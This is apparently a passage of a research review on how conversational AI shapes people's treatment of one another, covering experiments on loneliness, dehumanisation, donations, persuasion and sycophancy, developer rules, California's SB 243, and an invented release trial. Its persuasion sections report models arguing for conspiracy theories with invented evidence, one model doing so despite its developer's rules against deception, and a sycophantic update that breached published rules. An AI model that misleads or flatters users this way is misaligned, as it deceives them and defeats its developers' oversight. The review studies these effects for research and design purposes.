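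The results for Flourish and the French experiment don't necessarily conflict. Flourish repeatedly suggests that users do something with other people, whereas the French participants could choose any AI, and there is no particular reason to think it encouraged them to see others. Three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic AI didn't detectably change how much time people spent with others compared with a neutral AI, so talking to an AI doesn't always replace talking to people.

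AI can't take the place of company that someone doesn't have. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. But among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so AI may have comforted isolated people, or the less lonely among them may have been more willing to try it.

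### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would follow people who already use AI for at least three months. Researchers would randomly assign them to keep using AI, give it up, or give up something else they use about as much, such as a video site. If people saw more of their friends only after giving up AI, less screen time alone would not explain the change. Researchers should pay all groups the same, so that differences in pay don't affect who drops out.

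Zhao and colleagues' browser extension already blocks people who try to open ChatGPT. The researchers could also use it to ask people, at that moment, what they wanted from ChatGPT and, an hour later, what they did instead. The answers would show whether AI had been replacing contact with other people, such as a call to their mother, or mostly another tool, such as a search engine.

Participants could also wear a recorder that captures short samples of sound, like those in the research on declining speech, so that estimates of how much they talked wouldn't rely on memory. Friends and relatives could report how often they heard from each participant. *Living with AI Companions* points out that they are affected too, because when Ruth talks to a chatbot instead of Dana, Dana also misses a conversation.

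A fourth group could test the rival hypothesis by using an assistant that answers questions normally but sometimes suggests asking a friend or helps the user invite someone over. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1 on contact with other people would take about 1,180 people in each group if contact before and after correlated at 0.5, and more to allow for drop-out.

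## Testing whether habits formed with an AI carry over to people

AI may change how people treat each other, even if it doesn't change how often they meet. Someone who orders a voice assistant about all day could start talking to people at home the same way. Someone used to a chatbot that never gets tired may have less patience with a tired waiter. These habits could carry over in at least three ways.

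| What changes | Invented example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of speech | Ruth gets used to cutting off a voice assistant and starts cutting off Dana | People randomly assigned to practise the habit on an AI later use it more with a person than people who didn't practise |
| A view of what people are like | Ruth comes to think of call-centre workers as not very different from chatbots | After exposure to AI, people rate others as less (or more) capable of thought and feeling, and treat them accordingly |
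| Willingness to give or cooperate | Ruth becomes less generous to strangers | After talking to an AI about something else, people make a different choice when helping a person costs them something |

Several experiments described earlier found signs of carry-over. Clinicians who practised on an AI patient showed somewhat more empathy towards an actor, and a few more partisans chose to meet a real opponent after talking to a simulated one. People who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic AI expected to work harder to make someone close to them understand the problem. But each AI conversation was about the thing the researchers then measured. Whether ordinary AI use affects people's manners, their opinion of others or their generosity is a separate question.

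### A word that children learned from a voice assistant

In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker, Wang and colleagues taught 22 children aged five to ten a nonsense word. An animated character on a tablet, secretly operated by a researcher, told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. All the children learned to do this. Then a second character began to speak slowly, followed by the child's parent and then an unfamiliar researcher, all without mentioning the word. Parents spoke slowly again at home to repeat the test.

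| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second animated character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| The unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children used the word matter-of-factly with the characters, but 11 of the 13 who tried it on a parent in the laboratory turned it into a game. One girl laughed and told her mother, "You're not a robot!" before trying it. With the researcher, most children waited politely for the slow question to end, though some were visibly trying not to laugh.

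The study didn't need a comparison group to show where "bungo" came from, because no child would say it without having learned it, but a study of rudeness would need one, because children interrupt their parents whether or not they use Alexa. The parents also gave a very strong cue by suddenly talking like the characters in the same session. With only 22 children, the true share who would say "bungo" to a stranger could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

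The result is mildly reassuring about rudeness, because most children seem to have known not to interrupt a stranger the way they interrupted a machine. But "bungo" is an odd word that children would notice themselves using. They might find it harder to hold back a habit they aren't aware of, such as leaving out "please". Hiniker acknowledges in GeekWire, a technology news site, that voice assistants may still affect children in subtle ways.

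Hiniker and colleagues report that many parents fear voice assistants are a bad influence, but didn't test rudeness or politeness. Researchers could do so by giving some families an assistant that responds only to polite requests and others an ordinary one, then recording how the children ask a teacher for help some months later. Assistants could also be a good influence. Hiniker and colleagues cite an experiment in which interacting with a social robot led autistic children to speak more with other people than a control activity did.

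### Whether emotional AI makes people seem less human

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) tested whether AI that seems to have feelings changes how people see each other. Dehumanisation here means crediting others with somewhat less capacity to think or feel, which is milder than the word suggests.

Kim and McGill base their explanation on how people judge groups. Thinking about a politician involved in a scandal makes people trust politicians in general less, because that politician becomes part of their picture of the group. They argue that an AI with emotional abilities similarly becomes part of people's picture of human beings. Since people still think the AI has less of a mind than a person, including it lowers their view of humans.

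In one experiment, participants read an article claiming either that AI could respond to emotions with remarkable empathy or that it had no real emotional understanding. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who read about empathic AI rated AI higher than the other group did (41 versus 27) and the stranger lower (78 versus 83).

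The table lists the five main experiments, all preregistered. The second experiment takes up two rows.

| What participants saw | People | How human others seemed | Treatment of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | 195 | Not measured | More support for harsh working conditions after the dancing (*d* = 0.38) |
| The same videos, with a description of ordinary abilities | 451 in both versions | Less human after the dancing (*d* = 0.32) | Not measured |
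| The same videos, with a description that added X-ray and other superhuman vision | As above | More human after the dancing (*d* = 0.37) | Not measured |
| A description of an AI therapist, or of a program that analyses surveys | 651 | Less human after the therapist (*d* = 0.21) | Not measured |
| An article about AI with or without emotional abilities | 280 | Less human after the emotional AI (*d* = 0.27) | 65% against 52% chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in its warehouses |
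| A description of a customer service assistant that responds to emotions, or one that writes summaries | 331 | Less human after the emotional assistant (*d* = 0.23) | 37% against 50% gave a $0.25 bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff |

The reversal with superhuman vision fits the theory, because people compare themselves with an extreme example instead of grouping themselves with it. It also counts against the idea that people simply feel inferior to impressive machines. In the AI therapist experiment, a third group read about a program that makes medical diagnoses. This AI was cleverer but unemotional, and it had no significant effect on how human other people seemed to participants.

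The largest gap in this evidence is that no participants talked to an AI. They watched a short video or read a description, and the researchers measured the effects immediately. The London School of Economics, where Kim works, headlined its account *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a stronger claim than experiments without any interaction can support. People who chat with an AI every day may learn its limits and stop grouping it with humans.

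The donation result has other possible explanations. The description of the unemotional assistant mentioned transferring customers to a human operator, which may have reminded people of the staff who would benefit from the fund. An assistant that soothes upset customers could also have made the staff's work sound less stressful and their need for the money seem smaller.

The effects on how human other people seemed are also small for the number of participants. If the true effects in the last two experiments were exactly as large as the estimates, experiments of those sizes would have had about a 62% and a 56% chance of detecting them, and both would have succeeded only about one time in three. Kim and McGill found effects in the same direction in three further experiments, described in their *Methodological Details Appendix*. In the largest, with 844 people, those who saw a furniture website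 with a chatty, humanlike AI pledged 1,318 of a possible 5,000 bonus points to a housing charity, compared with 1,716 among those who saw a plainer AI (*d* = 0.23). But the same researchers ran these experiments, so they aren't independent replications.

Guingrich and Graziano, who ran the Replika trial, have a different theory. They propose that people who see a mind in an AI use the same social thinking on it as on each other, so their interactions with it carry over more to how they treat people. These effects could be good or bad. Researchers could compare the two theories by having people treat either a humanlike or a machinelike chatbot kindly or rudely, then seeing how they treat a person. If Kim and McGill are right, people who used the humanlike chatbot should treat the person somewhat worse, even if they were kind to the chatbot.

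### Giving money after talking to an AI

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants enter a lottery for £97 and decide how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others didn't discuss it with anyone.

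| Conversation beforehand | Average donation |
|---|---|
| With an AI | £25.80 |
| With another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But each group had only about 141 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.33, and the difference between the AI group and the group without advice was smaller, at about 0.19. Based on the published figures, talking to the AI could have lowered donations by up to about £10 or raised them by up to about £1, so the study doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to a charity. The groups also differed in that people with an adviser stated a preference before the conversation, whereas people without one made a single final decision.

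The AI's advice may have had little effect because it mostly went along with what people wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it recommended an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

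Maier and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, most of which used one-way advice. In economic games, human advice led to more prosocial choices than AI advice did. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI.

In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, Costello and Rand tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, in an experiment with 1,949 Americans. Donations to the foundation were 45.9% higher after a dialogue with the AI than after a control conversation, and 28.7% higher after a single AI-written message. But participants were dividing a dollar between the foundation and their favourite charity, so the AI changed where the money went without increasing the total given.

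*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,300 people in total, in which participants read short social media appeals and then chose whether to keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among charities. They gave slightly more in response to appeals written by AI than to those written by people. Waldvogel's *AI chatbot outperforms professional fundraisers in donation study* summarises a British study that found a much larger difference, with Claude nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children.

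These experiments show that AI can be good at asking for money, but not that talking to AI makes people more generous. Someone who gives to a malaria charity after hearing a strong case for it may be no readier to help a colleague move house. To test whether people become more generous, researchers would need to have them talk to an AI about something unrelated and then give them the chance to help a person. Maier and colleagues came closest by including a group that had no conversation, but their AI still discussed the donation itself.

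### A robot that admits its mistakes

The clearest early sign that a machine can improve how people treat each other comes from *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put 153 people into 51 groups of three, each with a small humanoid robot. Each team of four played 30 rounds of a railway-building game and could win a round only if every member did their part correctly.

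After each round, the robot made a vulnerable comment, made a neutral comment about the game or stayed silent. Vulnerable comments included personal stories, jokes and admissions, such as "Sorry, that was my fault. I wasn't sure where that piece went" (an invented example).

People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of this talk was between the humans, who also spent more and more time responding to each other as the game went on. They described their groups as more fun and positive, but not more supportive. Traeger and colleagues think the robot's comments made people more comfortable talking.

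Talking more isn't the same as being kinder, though it may help strangers get on. The researchers also measured everything while the robot was there, so they can't say whether the three people would have kept talking after it left. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a driving experiment in which Shirado and colleagues did check what happened once the machine's help ended. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other, sometimes with automatic steering or braking. After switching off the assistance, the researchers kept recording how people returned each other's concessions. A study with a talking robot could likewise keep recording how people talk to each other after the robot leaves.

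A robot's support can also reduce the support people give each other. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, a robot encouraged the outsider in a team with two insiders. The outsider spoke more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer of the small responses, such as "mm-hm", that show someone is listening.

### Why kindness to a chatbot doesn't answer the question

It is much easier to measure how people treat the AI than how they treat other people, since the AI is already part of the experiment. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, 244 people labelled pictures with a chatbot that got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong. The chatbot then apologised and explained its mistakes. People comforted it more if it had a human identity, expressed emotions or used emoticons. They were also more willing to help it if it had a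 human identity or expressed emotions. Some said they felt sorry for it.

Comforting a chatbot takes one sentence, and the chatbot has no history of letting you down. Someone could do it easily and still not call a friend who needs comfort. Being patient with a chatbot might be good practice for being patient with people, or it might leave less patience for them. To find out which, researchers have to observe how the same person treats other people afterwards.

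People may also behave similarly towards AI and humans for different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns most by betraying a partner who cooperates. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played this game repeatedly, most of them with GPT-5.2. A chat before each series of rounds raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, and people who could chat cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. But those playing the AI tended to cooperate whatever it did, while those playing a human tended to reciprocate. Each participant had only one kind of partner, so the experiment doesn't show whether playing with an AI changes how people later play with each other.

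*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that participants made similar choices under the labels "AI" and "human". Under each label, nearly half of participants expected cooperation and cooperated themselves. Other experiments have found that the label matters. Yasseri and colleagues describe one from 2019 in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned they were bots.

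Greater kindness to a chatbot could even accompany less kindness to people. Emotional expression made people kinder to the chatbot that mislabelled pictures, but in Kim and McGill's experiment, reading about an assistant with emotional abilities made people less likely to donate to customer service staff. If both results hold for real conversations, a company that chooses the chatbot its users comfort most might choose one that makes them less generous to people.

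## Designing a model that can change how people treat each other

A company that wants its chatbot to make people kinder has to make it able to influence them. Other people can use the same ability to make users more suspicious or hostile. Designers therefore have to decide how a model may influence people, who may instruct it to, and how to check the effects.

### The same model can mislead or correct

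In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory. In the experiments shown here, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence.

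| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control group that talked about an unrelated topic, but a general drift in people's answers can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

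When the researchers told a fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a capable model can resist such an instruction, although the other three recent models mostly complied.

A model that refuses one kind of harmful request may still comply with another. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation or child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost anything. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 followed the conspiracy instruction in 97% of conversations.

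A correction undid the harm. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversation. But the correction came within minutes, from people who had the full transcript, and someone who spreads a conspiracy theory on purpose won't send a correction.

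People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it. It rose by only about 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, a change that was not quite statistically significant. The posts were imaginary, so the results only show intentions, but they suggest that people misled in private won't necessarily spread the claim.

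### What makes an AI more persuasive

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 British political issues. The model tried to move them towards a set position, and they rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much various changes to the AI added to its persuasive effect.

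| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently afterwards | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9 for a small model that anyone can download, roughly matching an earlier GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards therefore can't stop somebody with modest resources from building a persuasive chatbot.

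Persuasive models mostly changed people's opinions by giving them a lot of information, and their accuracy fell. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 9.4 points and 16% inaccurate claims.

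The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Models may make inaccurate claims because they run out of accurate ones when they have to supply 25 in nine minutes. The result suggests that designers can demand accuracy without giving up much influence.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their ratings of policies. That is much more than the 11% retained in the studies of warmth towards a rival party, but those studies measured feelings about people. Researchers also paid the GPT-4o participants, and without payment few people may choose to spend nine minutes hearing arguments about rail fares.

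### A constraint to truth

In one experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it tried to promote a conspiracy theory under this rule, it raised belief 64% as much as it did without the rule. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't really try, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. These figures imply an average rise of about 4 points across all the conversations, roughly a third of the rise without the rule. The rule did not detectably weaken the model's arguments against conspiracy theories.

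The researchers did not preregister this experiment, but its result fits the finding that fabrication adds little. The rule considerably hinders dishonest persuaders, with almost no effect on honest ones.

The truth rule doesn't solve the problem, because a model can mislead people without stating anything false. For example, it can mention that a government once ran secret experiments and leave out that the programme had nothing to do with the theory it is promoting. Psychologists call this paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under the truth rule, promoting a theory raised belief in it by 5 points.

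Designers of chatbots meant to reduce hostility between groups need a rule that the overall picture of a group must be accurate, as well as each individual claim. A moving story about one immigrant may be true and still give a poor idea of immigrants in general. The chatbot that played a typical Republican gave Democrats a more accurate picture of Republicans, but its own answers differed noticeably from those of real Republicans. A designer could give such a chatbot survey data and have it mention how widely members of the party differ from one another.

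### Limits on affirmation

There is fairly strong evidence for limiting how much a model affirms its users. A model that justified people's conduct left them less willing to make amends than one that criticised it. Using a sycophantic AI for three weeks also left people less satisfied with their social lives than using a neutral one.

Constant criticism would be no better, so a sensible rule is to acknowledge a user's feelings separately from judging who was right. The chatbot can tell Ruth that being shouted at by a friend is horrible without saying she was right to leave the friend out. If it has too little information to judge, it can ask Ruth how Dana would describe what happened.

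Designers can test this rule by writing the same quarrel from both sides and giving each version to the model in a separate conversation. If it tells both Ruth and Dana that they did nothing wrong, it is agreeing with whoever is asking, which designers would be unlikely to notice from either reply alone.

### How much the model seeks a relationship

Making a model friendlier measurably increases people's attachment to it without measurably improving their health. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models left people sadder when each week's conversations ended. They also slightly increased people's reliance on the AI (by 2.7 points out of 100) and how much they were comfortable telling it (by 2.5 points). People found these models more engaging but no more helpful, so making an advice chatbot less friendly probably won't make it less useful.

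But the trial doesn't show that friendliness damages people's health, and a less friendly chatbot might lose users who would have benefited. The friendlier models joked, showed interest in users, confided in them and claimed human experiences, and nobody has tested these behaviours separately. Perhaps only confiding and claiming human experiences create attachment, in which case a designer could keep the jokes and the interest. A rule that chatbots must be truthful would already forbid them to claim human experiences.

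### Sending users back to people

A chatbot can suggest that the user ring a friend, or help them plan what to say. The best evidence that this helps is the trial in which preparing with an AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation. The well-being app that kept suggesting social activities also slightly increased users' sense of belonging. But no experiment has compared the same chatbot with and without such suggestions, so the effect of the suggestions themselves is unknown.

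If a chatbot mechanically suggests that people talk to someone, it could annoy them or hurt those who have nobody to ring. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, describes a related risk. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever feelings come up may learn to protect itself instead of helping the person. A sensible chatbot would ask who is in the user's life before suggesting they talk to someone.

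### Coaching and ghost-writing

Coaching gives people a chance to learn, and it lets Ruth honestly tell Dana that she wrote the apology. But its benefits have not been shown to last, and many people just want a decent condolence letter by this evening. Askell and colleagues suggest a useful test: whether the person would, on reflection, approve of relying on the AI. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming.

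By that test, a chatbot could simply write the condolence letter. For an apology to a close friend, it could first ask Ruth what she is sorry for and draft the apology from her answer. This takes her a minute longer, but at least the reasons are hers. If she still wants the chatbot to write the whole apology, it can.

### Disclosing persuasive aims

In the test of eight debunking dialogues, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to how far their belief fell. Someone who wants to persuade people honestly therefore has little reason to hide that aim.

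Warnings are weak protection. Labels saying that a chatbot might flatter people lowered their trust in it but didn't significantly reduce its influence. Disclosure matters mainly because it lets people decline the conversation. It should also name whoever chose the position the AI argues for, because people who read only "this AI may try to persuade you" won't know if a political party is paying for it.

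### What the developers' rules and the law require

In the October 2025 version of its rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits never to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), other rules are defaults, including truthfulness, objectivity and avoiding sycophancy, and users or developers can override the first two only with an explicit instruction.

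California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes, among others, chatbots used only for customer service. The table compares the law as passed in October 2025 with the two companies' rules.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Forbids targeted or large-scale manipulation | Forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses, and creating false impressions even with true statements | No general rule, but operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably think it human |
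| Flattery | Models should avoid it by default | Claude should avoid it and give no empty validation | No rule |
| Reliance | Won't train models to increase revenue or time that doesn't benefit the user | Claude should not foster reliance against the person's genuine interest | Operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours |

SB 243 deals mainly with immediate dangers. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services, and must take steps to keep sexual material from minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not prevent a chatbot from always telling adults that their friends are to blame.

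The companies' rules cover much more of what the experiments have studied. Anthropic has a rule against paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Askell and colleagues want Claude to provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety risk and trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

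But companies write these rules themselves, and their models don't always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when instructed to, and about 41% of its supporting claims were false, despite Anthropic's rules on deception. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI has published for its rules. Such tests examine a model's replies, so they can show whether it flatters users but not whether those users stopped phoning their friends.

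### Who decides what counts as prosocial?

A chatbot that favours reconciliation might send someone back to a violent partner. In a milder case, Ruth might be right to let her friendship with Dana end. A developer that trains a model to increase apologies is applying one view of how people should live to millions of quarrels it knows little about. OpenAI similarly argues that it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed instructions according to its view of what is good for society.

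A developer can reduce this problem by aiming for understanding instead of reconciliation. Ruth can come to see why the photographs hurt and still decide not to apologise. This aim isn't neutral either, because it assumes people should know how their actions affect others. But far more people would accept that assumption than would agree on who owes whom an apology. Safety has to come first where there are signs of violence or coercion.

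### Is warming people to a group political persuasion?

A deep-canvassing chatbot that reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants also increased support for pro-immigration policies. People who oppose those policies could fairly object if an ordinary assistant did this without being asked. The objection is weaker for a tool that rephrased messages about guns, because it made people more respectful of opponents without changing their views on gun laws.

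Researchers can check for political influence by measuring policy views alongside warmth towards the other party. They should also test the tool on members of both parties, because a system that makes Democrats like Republicans more, but not the reverse, gives one party an advantage even if its designers didn't intend it. Conversations that shift policy views belong in a service that people choose knowing its aim, not in a general assistant's default behaviour. Askell and colleagues add that a model talks to so many people that small nudges towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

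### Is it paternalistic to refuse people flattery?

More than half of the people who tried three kinds of AI wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They are adults, and they are free to choose friends who always take their side. A company that overrides this preference because it thinks it knows better is doing something that both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to avoid.

However, many people don't know they are choosing flattery. Participants in earlier experiments described a sycophantic AI as objective, and a preference based on that mistake deserves less weight. The company can respect an informed preference by giving users an explicit option, such as asking the chatbot to listen without judging. The chatbot can then be warm and keep its opinions to itself. It shouldn't say that Ruth did nothing wrong unless the facts support it, because she may act on that in ways that affect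 Dana, who never agreed to the arrangement.

### What commercial incentives do

Developers may set aside good rules because they need to keep customers. Among the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues scored, relationship-seeking increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The researchers think this is partly because developers train models on people's immediate reactions, and people like a friendly model more at first than they do later.

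The friendlier models lost most of their advantage in engagement as the trial went on, so a company that judges its models after a month instead of a minute would see less commercial reason to make them so friendly. But users' attachment didn't fade in the same way, and a company can make money from users who enjoy a product less and still find it hard to leave.

OpenAI's commitment not to train for revenue or unhelpful time on the site directly addresses this, but outsiders can't verify that the company keeps it without seeing which measurements it uses to choose between versions of a model. Publishing the results of a trial like the following one would be more convincing.

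### A release decision for an advice chatbot

Suppose a company has built a chatbot called Confer that advises people about quarrels. Confer asks about the other person's side, avoids quick verdicts and encourages users to talk to people they trust. Many people already ask the company's general assistant for such advice. The company has to decide whether to switch them to Confer and whether to advertise Confer to people who don't ask AI for such advice.

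The company recruits 4,500 people who have recently quarrelled with someone they know and randomly assigns them to three groups of 1,500. For three months, one group takes any quarrels to Confer, another takes them to the existing assistant, and the third writes about them in a journal without AI. Before assigning the groups, the company asks all participants whether the researchers may contact the other person in the quarrel, so the chatbot can't influence who agrees.

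After four weeks, each participant writes down what the other person was upset about, and that person says whether the account is fair. After three months, 1,200 people in each group report how much time they spend with friends and family. The company also tests Confer on 1,000 invented quarrels, each told from both sides, and 500 invented cases of violence or coercion. It files the following rules before the trial begins.

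| Outcome | Compared with | What would stop the release | Invented result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person calls the account fair | Existing assistant | No clear improvement | 58% against 50%, a gain of 8 points (2 to 14) |
| Time with friends and family | Existing assistant | A loss of 0.1 SD remains possible | +0.01 SD (−0.06 to 0.08) |
| Time with friends and family | Journal | A loss of 0.1 SD remains possible (stops advertising only) | −0.05 SD (−0.12 to 0.02) |
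| Tells both sides that they were right | Fixed limit | More than 20 of 1,000 quarrels | 11 |
| Urges someone to make up with a violent partner | Fixed limit | Any of 500 cases | 0 |

The result in the third row is inconclusive. The difference isn't significant, but the interval includes a loss of 0.12 standard deviations, which is more than the company had agreed to risk, so the company can't conclude that Confer has no effect on people's social lives. With 1,200 people in each group and a correlation of 0.5 between contact before and after, the interval extends about 0.07 either side of the estimate. If the estimate stayed at −0.05, the company would need answers from about 2,300 people in each group to rule out a loss of 0.1.

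The company's rules allow it to move existing users to Confer. People who used Confer understood the other side's complaint better than those who used the existing assistant, and the trial ruled out a loss of contact as large as 0.1 standard deviations relative to that assistant. The company can't yet advertise Confer to people who currently manage without AI.

To advertise more widely, the company needs a new trial with new participants, because adding people to the old one until the interval looked acceptable would give the company extra chances to pass by luck. If it changes Confer to suggest friends more often, it also has to repeat the other tests, because the new version might push people towards a violent partner where the old one didn't.

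Passing every test wouldn't make Confer safe for everyone. Even if testers found no bad replies in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, which could affect many people once millions use it. After release, the company could have reviewers rate a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, on a scale like the one Anthropic uses. That scale rates problems such as distorted beliefs from none to severe, and also records attachment, dependence and the user's vulnerability. If severe ratings became more common than with the existing assistant, the company would withdraw Confer and switch people back.
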